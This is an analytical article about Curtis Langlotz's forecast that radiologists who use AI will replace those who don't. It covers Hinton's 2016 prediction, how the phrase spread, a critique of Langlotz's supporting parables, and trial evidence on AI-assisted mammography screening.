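# Curtis Langlotz's forecast that radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't

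## The 2016 predictions, Langlotz's reply and how it spread

"Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't" is a forecast by Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford University, who dates it to a 2017 tweet. He usually begins by saying that AI will not replace radiologists. He was responding to predictions, most of them from 2016, that software that recognises patterns in images would soon eliminate the specialty. Business writers and chief executives have since applied his forecast to all kinds of work.

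A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images (X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans) and reports the findings to the doctor who requested the images. Radiologic technologists, a separate occupation, usually operate the scanners. According to the biography printed with an interview by Book (2024), Langlotz earned his medical degree, a master's in artificial intelligence and a PhD in the handling of medical information at Stanford, spent 20 years on the faculty of the University of Pennsylvania, and returned to Stanford in 2014. He was president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) for 2023–24. In Stanford University's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*, he dates his study of AI to the 1980s. He also has a financial interest in the subject, since the disclosures under his 2019 editorial on whether AI will replace radiologists list stock options from companies he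 advised and AI research contracts from GE, Philips and Siemens.

### What Hinton said, and where

The best known of the predictions came from Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from many examples. He made it on stage at a 2016 conference in Toronto, which the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology* (2017), a radiology trade press report, dates the remark to October that year.

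In a surviving video, Hinton compared a radiologist to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, because it would get a lot more experience. He then added a hedge that many retellings drop: "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The hedge moves the deadline for his prediction from late 2021 to late 2026.

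A second version of Hinton's remark appeared in the *New Yorker* the following spring. Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, quotes Hinton as telling him that a radiologist is "like Wile E. Coyote in the cartoon", with no ground underneath. This version also includes the five-year forecast and "It might be ten years." Reports often combine the two versions. The plain "coyote" and the remark about already having plenty of radiologists come from the stage, while the name "Wile E." comes from the magazine. Langlotz used the magazine version in his talks. A report of one talk dates that version to 2016, but Health Imaging's *AI think piece* places the article in the issue of 3 April 2017.

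In both versions, Hinton mentions having said the same thing earlier at a hospital, where it was poorly received. This probably explains why, in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he remembered the prediction as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. Although the hospital talk may have been private, he also made the prediction publicly in Toronto.

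The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time, but almost ten years later he separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would perform the diagnostic task, but his prescription to stop training radiologists depended on much outside that expertise, including what else radiologists do and who would do it instead. Press summaries tended to merge the two, turning "do better than radiologists" into a statement that the specialty would be obsolete. Hinton did not use that word in Toronto, though his coyote comparison seems to imply it.

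### The other forecasts

Langlotz wrote up his answer in a 2019 editorial, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* He identified 2016 as the year in which "the hype peaked" and cited three other forecasts alongside Hinton's.

Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist who helped design the Affordable Care Act, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists". Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that many parts of the work of doctors and other professionals are "routine and process-based" and don't require judgment or empathy. A computer scientist forecast in *The Economist* that AI would replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants. Langlotz describes him only as a Stanford luminary and the founder of Google's deep learning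 project, but *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*, a study of French medical students, identifies him as Andrew Ng.

These forecasts differ in strength. Displacing much of a profession's work is less drastic than abolishing the profession, and Ng's comparison put two jobs in order without giving a year for either. *An evaluation of information online on artificial intelligence in medical imaging* records two bolder forecasts. An architect of the Affordable Care Act said at the 2016 meeting of the American College of Radiology that computers would replace radiologists in four to five years, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said in 2017 that the radiologist's role would be obsolete in five.

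Radiologists were debating whether machines would replace them before Langlotz's tweet. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) reports on a session about the question at the society's annual meeting in late 2016. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic expected deep learning to produce reports for mammograms and chest X-rays within about five years, and for most diagnostic imaging within 15 to 20. Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland thought it "silly" to expect replacement in 20 years or in the lifetime of anyone present, and predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years. Two trainees had recently emailed Siegel to ask whether they should quit. By the end of the session, the two men agreed that computers would take over many of radiologists' tasks, but that this was different from taking over the profession.

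Others shared the trainees' worry. A physician writing in The New Republic, who was in college in 2016, knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of the predictions. According to the French study, radiology fell from the most attractive specialty among new residents in 2012 to seventh in 2017. But that comparison starts four years before Hinton spoke, so the drop is weak evidence of the forecasts' effect.

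### What the forecasters said later

Hinton publicly revised his position in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder quotes him as saying in the same interview that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

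In the Big Technology interview a year later, Hinton explained how he had come to make the mistake. He had assumed that the number of scans was fixed, but doctors order more of them when reading becomes cheaper and faster. He had also based his "model for radiologist" on a former student, a doctor who "didn't particularly like people" and had gone into radiology, where he did nothing but interpret scans.

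If Hinton meant only image analysis in 2016, as he clarified in 2025, his advice to stop training radiologists does not follow, since trainees also learn many other skills. The advice does follow if image analysis is the whole job, which by his own account is roughly what he believed. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists perhaps consulted in "a few very tricky cases" and continuing to discuss treatment with patients. Asked whether there would be more radiologists or fewer, he said he did not know for sure.

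Ten years later, Emanuel has not retreated, and the same disagreement now covers more of medicine. In August 2026 he and his co-authors argued in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, that autonomous AI superior to physicians would probably be ready for some medical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) lists the tasks on which they say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors. These go well beyond reading images and include taking a history, choosing tests, making the diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They add that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine and that physicians "have to be in the loop".

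### Langlotz's reply

Langlotz was giving his answer in public by the spring of 2017, though the reports don't show him using its famous wording yet. On 9 May he spoke at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia in San Jose, to an audience of mostly software developers. According to AuntMinnie's report of that day, he described emails from medical students who wondered whether radiology was still a viable career. He then asked who would fly in an aeroplane without a human pilot, and few people raised their hands.

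Langlotz told Book that the line was "a tweet of mine from back in 2017", written when there was much concern about replacement, but he didn't give the day. The earliest use with a firm date is his talk at the RSNA meeting in Chicago on 27 November 2017, which Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017) describes. He opened this part of the talk with Hinton's coyote, read out several alarming headlines, repeated the question about the pilotless aeroplane, and ended by asking whether AI would ever replace radiologists. "I say the answer is no," he said, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't."

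Langlotz's May 2019 editorial ends with almost the same words. In Chicago he had asked whether AI would replace radiologists and answered no. In the editorial he called "Will AI replace radiologists?" the wrong question, and said "the right answer" was that radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't. A few lines earlier he still described the danger to radiologists as "overblown", for reasons ranging from the rarity of many diseases to the history of bank tellers. But the closing sentence, which is the one people quote, was now only about which radiologists would prosper.

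The line therefore contains two forecasts. The *survival claim* is that AI will not replace radiologists as a profession. The *displacement claim* is that radiologists who use AI will replace those who do not.

Whether the profession survives is a separate question from whether radiologists who use AI replace those who don't. If there are more scans than the available radiologists can read, every radiologist keeps a job, with or without AI. If a radiologist with AI reads twice as many scans as before and the number of scans stays the same, users could replace all the non-users, as Langlotz predicted, and leave the profession half its former size, because his sentence does not imply that the replacement will be one for one.

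Neither claim has a date or a measure, whereas Hinton's forecast had a deadline and a rough test. Langlotz named no year by which the non-users would be gone and no number of radiologists that would count as failure to survive. He also didn't define "use". A radiologist whose hospital runs software in the background to move urgent scans up the queue might count as a user, and so might one who has a program draft every report. If nearly everyone adopts AI, almost no non-users would remain to be displaced, and it would be hard to tell a fulfilled forecast from the ordinary spread of new equipment.

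People can easily treat evidence that radiologists are surviving AI as evidence that those who use it are displacing those who don't, and Langlotz has done so himself. When Book asked him about the quotation after the 2023 RSNA meeting, he replied that fears of AI replacing radiologists had turned out to be "really unfounded", which addresses only survival. In the same interview he named a shortage of radiologists as a major challenge for the field. A practice that cannot fill its posts has little reason to dismiss a competent radiologist for not using AI, so the shortage that supports the survival claim may also weaken the displacement claim.

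### A form of words older than the forecast

Michael Trucano, an adviser on technology in schools, used the same sentence pattern about teachers before Langlotz applied it to radiologists. It appears in his World Bank blog post *Will technology replace teachers?*, which probably dates from about 2014 because it mentions a "recent" lecture by the journalist Walter Isaacson. Trucano had heard teachers worry about being replaced since the late 1990s, when he was helping to bring computers into schools in Ghana. He answered that "teachers who use technology will replace those who do not". Much of his reasoning matches what radiologists would say a few years later: machines take over routine tasks, and the person's role becomes more central.

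Others in radiology were expressing similar ideas in 2017. Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital spoke in the same session as Langlotz at the Nvidia conference in May, and told the audience that the contest was not man versus machine but "man with machine, versus man without machine". He wanted to be the one with the machine. About three weeks later he repeated the point to a society of imaging informatics specialists in Pittsburgh, where Ridley (2017), in *SIIM*, recorded it as "man with AI versus man without AI". Dreyer described a rivalry between colleagues but did not say that one would replace the other.

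In July 2017 the *Harvard Business Review* published *The Business of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, two economists of technology. Its last sentence is Langlotz's line with managers in place of radiologists and a time frame, "over the next decade". The article also uses radiologists as an example of people whom image-reading software would free to focus on critical cases and talk with patients. The date of Langlotz's tweet is uncertain, so the order in which these versions appeared is too, and nothing shows that any of them was taken from another. Langlotz applied an idea that was circulating at the time to radiology, the one profession whose end experts had just predicted.

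### From radiology to every job

Radiology's own institutions were the first to repeat the line, often with small changes. A column in HealthManagement (2018), by a writer close to the American College of Radiology, changed "will" to "may", saying that radiologists who make use of AI "may replace those who don't". That July, *Will artificial intelligence solve the human resource crisis in healthcare?* extended the forecast to all medical professionals and added "probably". The RSNA publicised the 2019 editorial, which its journal had published, in a notice titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*.

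By 2021 the line had reached radiological societies on several continents. The European Society of Radiology collected reports from its partners abroad that year, and in *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021* (Mahoney, McGinty and colleagues, 2022), the Chinese Society of Radiology quotes Langlotz by name and adds that his forecast is becoming reality in China. The Saudi society offered a variant in which a visible radiologist who uses AI will never be replaced by it. This variant treats AI as the threat and using it as the protection, whereas Langlotz had said that AI was no threat but that a colleague who used it might be.

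Langlotz heard his line quoted in the opening session of the RSNA meeting of November 2023, where he began his term as president. By then the general public was encountering versions that didn't mention radiologists. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School had published one about all humans that year, in an opinion piece listed by Lakhani (2023). By the summer of 2024, the economist Richard Baldwin's wording, "it's somebody using AI that will take your job", was familiar enough that Business Insider asked in a headline whether it was true (*This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart*, 2024).

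The most prominent speaker of the general version of the forecast has been Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the processors that most AI runs on. In a May 2025 conversation with the financier Michael Milken, transcribed by the Milken Institute (2025), Huang said that every job would be affected and that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI". He called this "unquestionable" and fairly common sense. He repeated the claim in April 2026, according to Angelo's (2026) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*. He put it more gently to Carnegie Mellon University's 2026 graduates, telling them that AI was "not likely to replace you" but that someone who knew how to use it might, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Has a Surprising Message for Graduates*.

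Langlotz has not changed his mind either. In a 2026 article in Knowable Magazine, nine years after the tweet, he repeated the line as the thing radiologists most need to appreciate, and he still gave no date for the forecast. He also said the field was "just at the very beginning" of learning how to combine human and machine.

The fullest criticism of the general formula comes from the business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary, who calls it "true, but utterly useless" in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* (Choudary, 2025). The formula does not specify which job, what kind of AI or what sort of use, and Choudary thinks it comforts people into believing that learning the tools will keep them safe. His best example is the typist. Word processors made documents easy to correct, so everyone began to type for themselves and typing stopped being a full-time job. The threat to typists was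 this change, and not, as they could have told themselves, another typist with a word processor.

Alberto Romero had proposed a friendlier reading a few months earlier in *AI Won't Take Your Job, a Person Using AI Will* (Romero, 2024), in which the person who replaces you is you, once you have started using the tools. This may well describe what happens in most offices, but it drops the displacement claim, since a worker who replaces an earlier version of himself has pushed nobody out. It also doesn't fit the case of the typist, who could adopt the word processor on the first day and still lose the job.

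Langlotz's original is less exposed to Choudary's complaint than Huang's version because it names the job. But the typist example is still a problem for the claim that radiologists who use AI will survive. The equivalent for radiologists would be other doctors reading scans themselves with AI's help. A few lines before its famous ending, the 2019 editorial suggests that AI might let nonradiologists in underserved areas draw on subspecialty expertise, "perhaps on their mobile devices". Langlotz counted this as a benefit to patients, which it would be, but he did not discuss how it would affect radiologists if the practice spread to places that already have them.

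## The argument for augmentation, premise by premise

Langlotz's line ends a short 2019 editorial in which he argues mostly by comparison with other machines and other jobs. He calls these comparisons parables and uses them to make a case for *augmentation*, the use of AI to help a person do a job better or faster while that person stays responsible for the result. His four main premises are that (1) radiologists master new machines, (2) they diagnose far more conditions than any algorithm covers, (3) automation need not reduce employment, and (4) AI will work like an autopilot with a human in command. He also asserts, in a couple of sentences, that human and machine together do better than either alone.

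Langlotz had a financial stake in his forecast. The editorial's disclosures list a consulting fee for advising whiterabbit.ai, and stock options in that company and in Nines.ai, GalileoCDS and Bunker Hill, as well as research contracts with scanner manufacturers. A company that sells AI to radiologists wants them to stay in business and to worry about falling behind, and Langlotz's forecast encourages both. But in an interview the year before, Health Imaging's *Curt Langlotz at SIIM 2018*, he said the industry's usual business model, selling a narrow range of imaging applications, was "not so amazing", and he expected a correction.

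### 1. Radiologists master new machines

When manufacturers demonstrated the first MRI scanners, some people speculated that radiologists would disappear. The images had such high contrast that abnormalities looked obvious, and in theory a primary care doctor could act on them without help. Langlotz told Health Imaging that at least one manufacturer planned to sell directly to non-radiologists.

The scanners needed a lot of configuration before their images could separate one possible diagnosis from another. The images also contained artefacts, features that the machine creates and a reader can mistake for disease. Radiologists learned the physics, made it a standard part of specialist training, and became the people who could tell an artefact from a tumour. Langlotz expects that they will likewise know where AI algorithms fail, even if they don't build the algorithms themselves.

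This precedent is weakened by the fact that MRI scanners produce images, whereas AI interprets them. Each new scanner gave radiologists more to read, but software that reads scans competes with them for that work. Imaging also doesn't automatically belong to radiologists, since cardiologists read most ultrasound scans of the heart. Langlotz could reply that somebody still has to catch the software's mistakes, and that radiologists are the obvious candidates. But learning to spot those mistakes may be harder than learning MRI physics was, because a teacher can explain the physical cause of an MRI artefact, while a neural network's errors often have no such explanation.

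### 2. The long tail of diagnoses

Langlotz cited a catalogue of almost 20,000 terms for diseases and their signs on images, with more than 50,000 causal links between them. The algorithms of 2019 looked for a single disease or a handful. He granted that they were good at "identifying horses", but said they were a long way from recognising zebras, medical slang for rare diseases.

This remained a fair description of the products for years. Almost ten years after Hinton's prediction, Gans quoted the writer Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models were still limited to one question about one type of image. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

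The catalogue protects radiologists less than its size suggests, however. Common conditions make up most of what a radiologist sees, so software that handled a few hundred findings well could take over much of the reading without having to recognize rare ones. By 2026 such software existed for one part of the body. *RADAR*, published in *Science* that September, describes a single model from the Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou. The model covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures on abdominal CT scans.

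RADAR's developers had built a separate model for each cancer, which took two or three years each time. One of them, Zhang Jianpeng, wondered whether they would finish in a lifetime, according to *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Watching radiologists check the abdomen organ by organ gave him the idea for RADAR, which does the same. It learned from more than 400,000 scans by matching each organ in the image with the sentences about that organ in the radiologist's report, so nobody had to label the images by hand. To test for a finding, it compares the image with one phrase for the finding's presence and another for its absence.

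RADAR's average AUC across the 146 findings was 0.913. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the finding than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At eight other medical centres the average was about 0.895. 新智元 reports that RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals.

RADAR was much weaker at telling similar abnormalities apart than at detecting them, and a diagnosis requires both. In *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) gave it scans of 517 patients. Each patient had one of two types of cancer that begin in the liver, a cancer that had spread there, or a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels). RADAR chose the correct diagnosis from these four 54.4% of the time. It called 129 of the 421 malignant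 tumours haemangiomas, a mistake that could delay treatment. This is probably because RADAR scores each finding separately and its developers never trained it to choose between possible diagnoses.

Yamagishi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the unchanged model's internal features, using images from before and after the injection of contrast dye. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and only five malignant tumours were misclassified as haemangiomas. RADAR's internal features apparently contained most of the information needed to tell the tumours apart, even though its ordinary output didn't show it. The patients all came from one hospital, and the researchers could not rule out that the classifier relied on something other than the tumour.

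They ran the same test on Merlin, an American model for abdominal CT that the US National Institutes of Health had promoted in *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026). Merlin had no suitable code for haemangioma, so it had only three options. It scored 45.6%, less than the 52% it would have scored by answering "metastasis" every time.

General-purpose chatbots allow a broader test because they aren't restricted to one organ or type of scan. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested them on 50 deliberately difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the test's developers at Ashoka University in India announced in CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% on the same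 cases.

The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

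This near-tie is a little odd, because the same model had trailed radiologists by 32 points on the first version of the test. The cases, the panel of radiologists or the marking must account for much of the change. Newer versions of the leading models have since come out. The main remaining difference between the models and the radiologists was that the models answered too often. Several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more of the questions.

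Results on other tests vary widely. In August 2025 the best general model matched expert radiologists on quiz cases from the RSNA's annual meeting, according to Morton, in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*. In 2026 Harrison.ai tested its own radiology model on part of the exam that British radiologists take to qualify. Axis Imaging News reported that Harrison.ai's model passed and every other model failed. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes such failures to a lack of specialist knowledge in open and general-purpose models. But on the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, the models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the leading general ones.

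The long tail therefore protects radiologists less than it did in 2019. Langlotz was describing what AI could not yet do, and the premise supports the survival claim only as long as AI still cannot do it.

### 3. Bank tellers and cash machines

Langlotz uses bank tellers to argue that automation need not destroy an occupation. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 485,000 to 527,000. The tellers' work shifted from counting out cash to more interesting transactions.

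Langlotz then writes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 600,500 tellers in 2008 and "projects that this number grew to 638 000 in 2018". The editorial appeared in May 2019, when 2018 was already over, but he took the forecast from an *Economist* article published in June 2011. The forecast was badly wrong. The Bureau's own figure for 2018 was roughly 470,000, lower than the number Langlotz gives for 1985, and by 2023 it was around 350,000.

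The economist James Bessen, whose 2015 book Langlotz cites, explained why tellers did well at first. Cash machines took over the teller's main task and reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The occupation shrank only later, when online and phone banking removed the reason to visit a branch and banks closed branches. The equivalent for radiologists would again be other doctors having scans read without a radiologist.

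Hundreds of thousands of tellers still have jobs, so a defender of Langlotz can point out that the occupation has survived, but few people choosing a career would find that reassuring. The example shows that an occupation can grow for decades alongside a machine that does part of its work, but we can't infer from it what happens after that.

### 4. The autopilot

In the November 2017 talk that Stanford AIMI describes, Langlotz supported his question about who would fly without a human pilot by comparing flying to reading scans. He said that both depend on perception, carry high risk and require a person to digest a lot of data before deciding. The editorial extends the comparison to the whole cockpit. Software would search for lung nodules, measure tumours over time and compare organ volumes with the normal range, while radiologists would spend their time on judgment. If a sensor fails, a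 properly trained pilot "can look out the window and countermand the system".

Radiologists can check AI's output against the scan only if they can still read the scan without the software. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, told 新智元 that young doctors with AI can write reports close to a senior doctor's standard, but fall back to their own level without it. Xiao wants them to make their own judgment first and then have the AI check it. Evidence from another specialty suggests that existing skills can fade too. In a Polish study that The Decoder cites, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations without it, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

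The comparison also leaves out the size of the cockpit crew. A long-distance airliner of the early 1950s might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s manufacturers were designing large airliners for just two pilots. Passengers' insistence on a human at the controls did not save the other three jobs. When an audience says it wouldn't board a plane with no pilot, that shows only that people want at least one.

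Pilots are also protected in a way radiologists aren't, because every flight needs its own crew on board, while one radiologist can supervise software at a dozen hospitals from a single desk. Pilots stayed in demand because air travel grew, not because of the autopilot, and growth in scanning might keep radiologists in demand in the same way.

### Computer-aided detection

Langlotz includes one example of AI that disappointed, *computer-aided detection* (CAD), which is software that marks suspicious spots on an image for a radiologist to check. US regulators approved it for mammograms in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Then Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to pay extra for it. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

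Constance Lehman and colleagues tested whether computer-aided detection (CAD) helped, in a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Langlotz cites. They collected 625,625 digital screening mammograms of 323,973 women, taken between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. The radiologists used CAD for about 496,000 of the mammograms and read the other 130,000 without it. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

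| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the radiologist caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The study was not a randomised trial, so the radiologists who used CAD might have been weaker readers to begin with. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. These radiologists caught fewer cancers when they used it.

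Langlotz suspects that radiologists learned to ignore CAD because it raised so many false alarms, and he hopes that more accurate algorithms will avoid this. Even accurate algorithms could have the same problem if they check for enough findings at once. If a model checked for 146 findings and raised a false alarm for each on 5% of scans, a normal scan would get about seven false alarms on average.

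He tells the story as a warning against hype but doesn't mention that it also counts against his own last sentence. For years, radiologists who used AI worked alongside radiologists who didn't, and the users were no better at finding cancer. An employer choosing on accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the users. CAD spread anyway because Medicare paid for it. Someone who looked only at the 2008 adoption rate could have concluded that users were replacing non-users, but mostly the same radiologists had started using the software.

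### The dissenters

Some people in the field thought at the time that radiologists were reassuring themselves too easily. Three months after the editorial, Mazurowski (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence May Cause a Significant Disruption to the Radiology Workforce*, went through six common arguments against the replacement of large numbers of radiologists:

- AI will never match their performance.
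- They do more than interpret images.
- If AI takes over much of the reading, they will spend the time with patients and other doctors instead.
- Regulators would never allow it.
- The problems of legal liability are insurmountable.
- Patients would never fully trust an algorithm.

Mazurowski, a researcher at Duke University, found some merit in several of these but concluded that none was enough to rule out a significant disruption. Langlotz's case overlaps with parts of the list. His point about the long tail is a milder version of the argument about performance, and his pilotless aeroplane example appeals to patients' trust. The argument about spending more time with patients works only if somebody wants those extra conversations and pays for them, which the editorial also fails to address.

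Mazurowski's conclusion doesn't directly contradict the survival claim, because a specialty could be significantly disrupted and still exist. But Langlotz's reassuring tone doesn't suggest such a disruption.

In early 2020 a radiologist named Schier, who worked for the imaging company RadNet, went further in Radiology Business' *Hello AI, Goodbye Radiology as We Know It*. Google researchers had just reported in *Nature* that their system read screening mammograms more accurately than radiologists, and Schier called this "the beginning of the end" of diagnostic radiology. He thought radiologists would have little say in how AI is used, because governments, insurers and imaging companies would decide, and they want accuracy and low costs. He expected them to require radiologists to use AI if it makes them better, and to have AI read alone if it does better that way than with a radiologist.

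Langlotz predicted neither outcome. If radiologists are required to use AI, there are no non-users to replace, and if AI reads alone, using it doesn't protect anyone's job. CAD supports Schier on who decides, since Medicare's payments drove its adoption. But the payments came long before good evidence that the software worked, which suggests he had too much faith in how those decisions are made. Schier did not expect AI to replace every radiologist. In a separate commentary, quoted in Radiology Business' *If you think AI will never replace radiologists*, he rejected both the view that radiologists will go extinct and the view that AI will only ever assist them, but put the truth "in the direction of the first".

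Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his prescription, which follows only if nothing else in the job requires a radiologist. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans co-wrote, lists five roles that would remain for humans in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overriding the machine when judgment requires it. According to Mousa's article, diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time.

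The same distinction creates a difficulty for Langlotz, because the roles left to humans may not go to radiologists. *Prediction Machines* leaves open whether radiologists are best placed to fill them, whether other specialists will take over, or whether a new job will emerge that combines radiology with pathology. Langlotz answers with the precedent of MRI, where radiologists kept the work by learning the machine better than anyone else. His bet is reasonable, but it depends on radiologists doing the same with AI.

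### Survival argued, displacement asserted

Nearly all of the editorial before its last sentence is about whether radiologists will still have work. Its premises make it plausible that they will, at least as long as AI needs supervision and other doctors leave that supervision to radiologists. The premises don't establish how many radiologists would be needed.

The displacement claim holds only if radiologists who use AI do noticeably better or faster work than those who don't, and employers choose them over the others for that reason. In the editorial, Langlotz supports the first condition only by briefly asserting that human and machine together perform better than either alone, citing a 1989 study of a diagnostic program and a 2018 study of knee MRI. He gives no support for the assumption that employers would act on the difference.

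The parables don't support the forecast either. Tellers didn't lose their jobs to colleagues who were better with cash machines, and navigators and flight engineers didn't lose theirs to peers who used an autopilot. MRI is the closest parallel to what Langlotz expects of AI, and radiologists taught it to all their trainees. He notes approvingly that they have begun to do the same with AI. If that continues, most radiologists who don't use AI will learn it or retire rather than lose their jobs to colleagues who do.

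## Whether a radiologist with AI does better than either alone

In 2019 Langlotz asserted, without giving a reason, that human and machine together do better than either alone. In 2026 he told Knowable Magazine that this is because they are "different kinds of intelligence". They make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

### The nodule example

Langlotz imagines an AI tool that detects 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans, compared with 90% for radiologists. He says a radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the tool missed, though some people would conclude from these figures that AI should replace radiologists.

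Suppose there are 1,000 nodules and the AI's misses are independent of the radiologist's. Both find 855 of them. The AI alone finds another 95, the radiologist alone finds another 45, and both miss 5. At best, the pair would keep every nodule that either one found, for a total of 995, compared with 950 for the AI by itself.

A real radiologist has to decide which of the AI's marks to believe. If the radiologist keeps all 45 nodules that only they found, the pair still beats the AI alone as long as the radiologist wrongly dismisses fewer than 45, or about 47%, of the 95 that only the AI found. That is a generous margin, but it shrinks if the radiologist and the AI miss the same nodules. They probably do to some extent, because tiny or faint nodules are hard for either to see.

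| Of the AI's 50 misses, the radiologist also misses | Found only by the AI | Found only by the radiologist | Perfect pair finds | Pair beats the AI if it wrongly dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent misses) | 95 | 45 | 995 | fewer than 45 of 95 (47%) |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 975 | fewer than 25 of 75 (33%) |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 950 | never |

The example also leaves out false alarms. If every mark were a real nodule, the radiologist should accept them all. In practice some marks are wrong, and a radiologist who tries to reject those will dismiss some real nodules too. A radiologist who accepts every mark finds the most nodules but also sends the most healthy patients for further tests.

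There is good evidence from breast screening that the errors differ. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compares an AI system with the first of the two radiologists who read each of 249,402 Danish mammograms. When set to match these first readers' rate of false alarms, the AI flagged 1,273 of the 2,033 cancers, and the first readers flagged 1,291. But the AI flagged 117 interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings after the screening missed them, while the first readers flagged only 39. The first readers did better on the cancers that screening had caught, though this comparison favours them, since a cancer only counts as caught if radiologists found it.

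### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence that AI improves radiologists' results comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

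For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the mammogram before turning on the marks. They were also told to call back any woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the results from the following two years.

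| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, the same reduction as in the 2023 interim results. AI did far better than computer-aided detection, which had not made radiologists more accurate.

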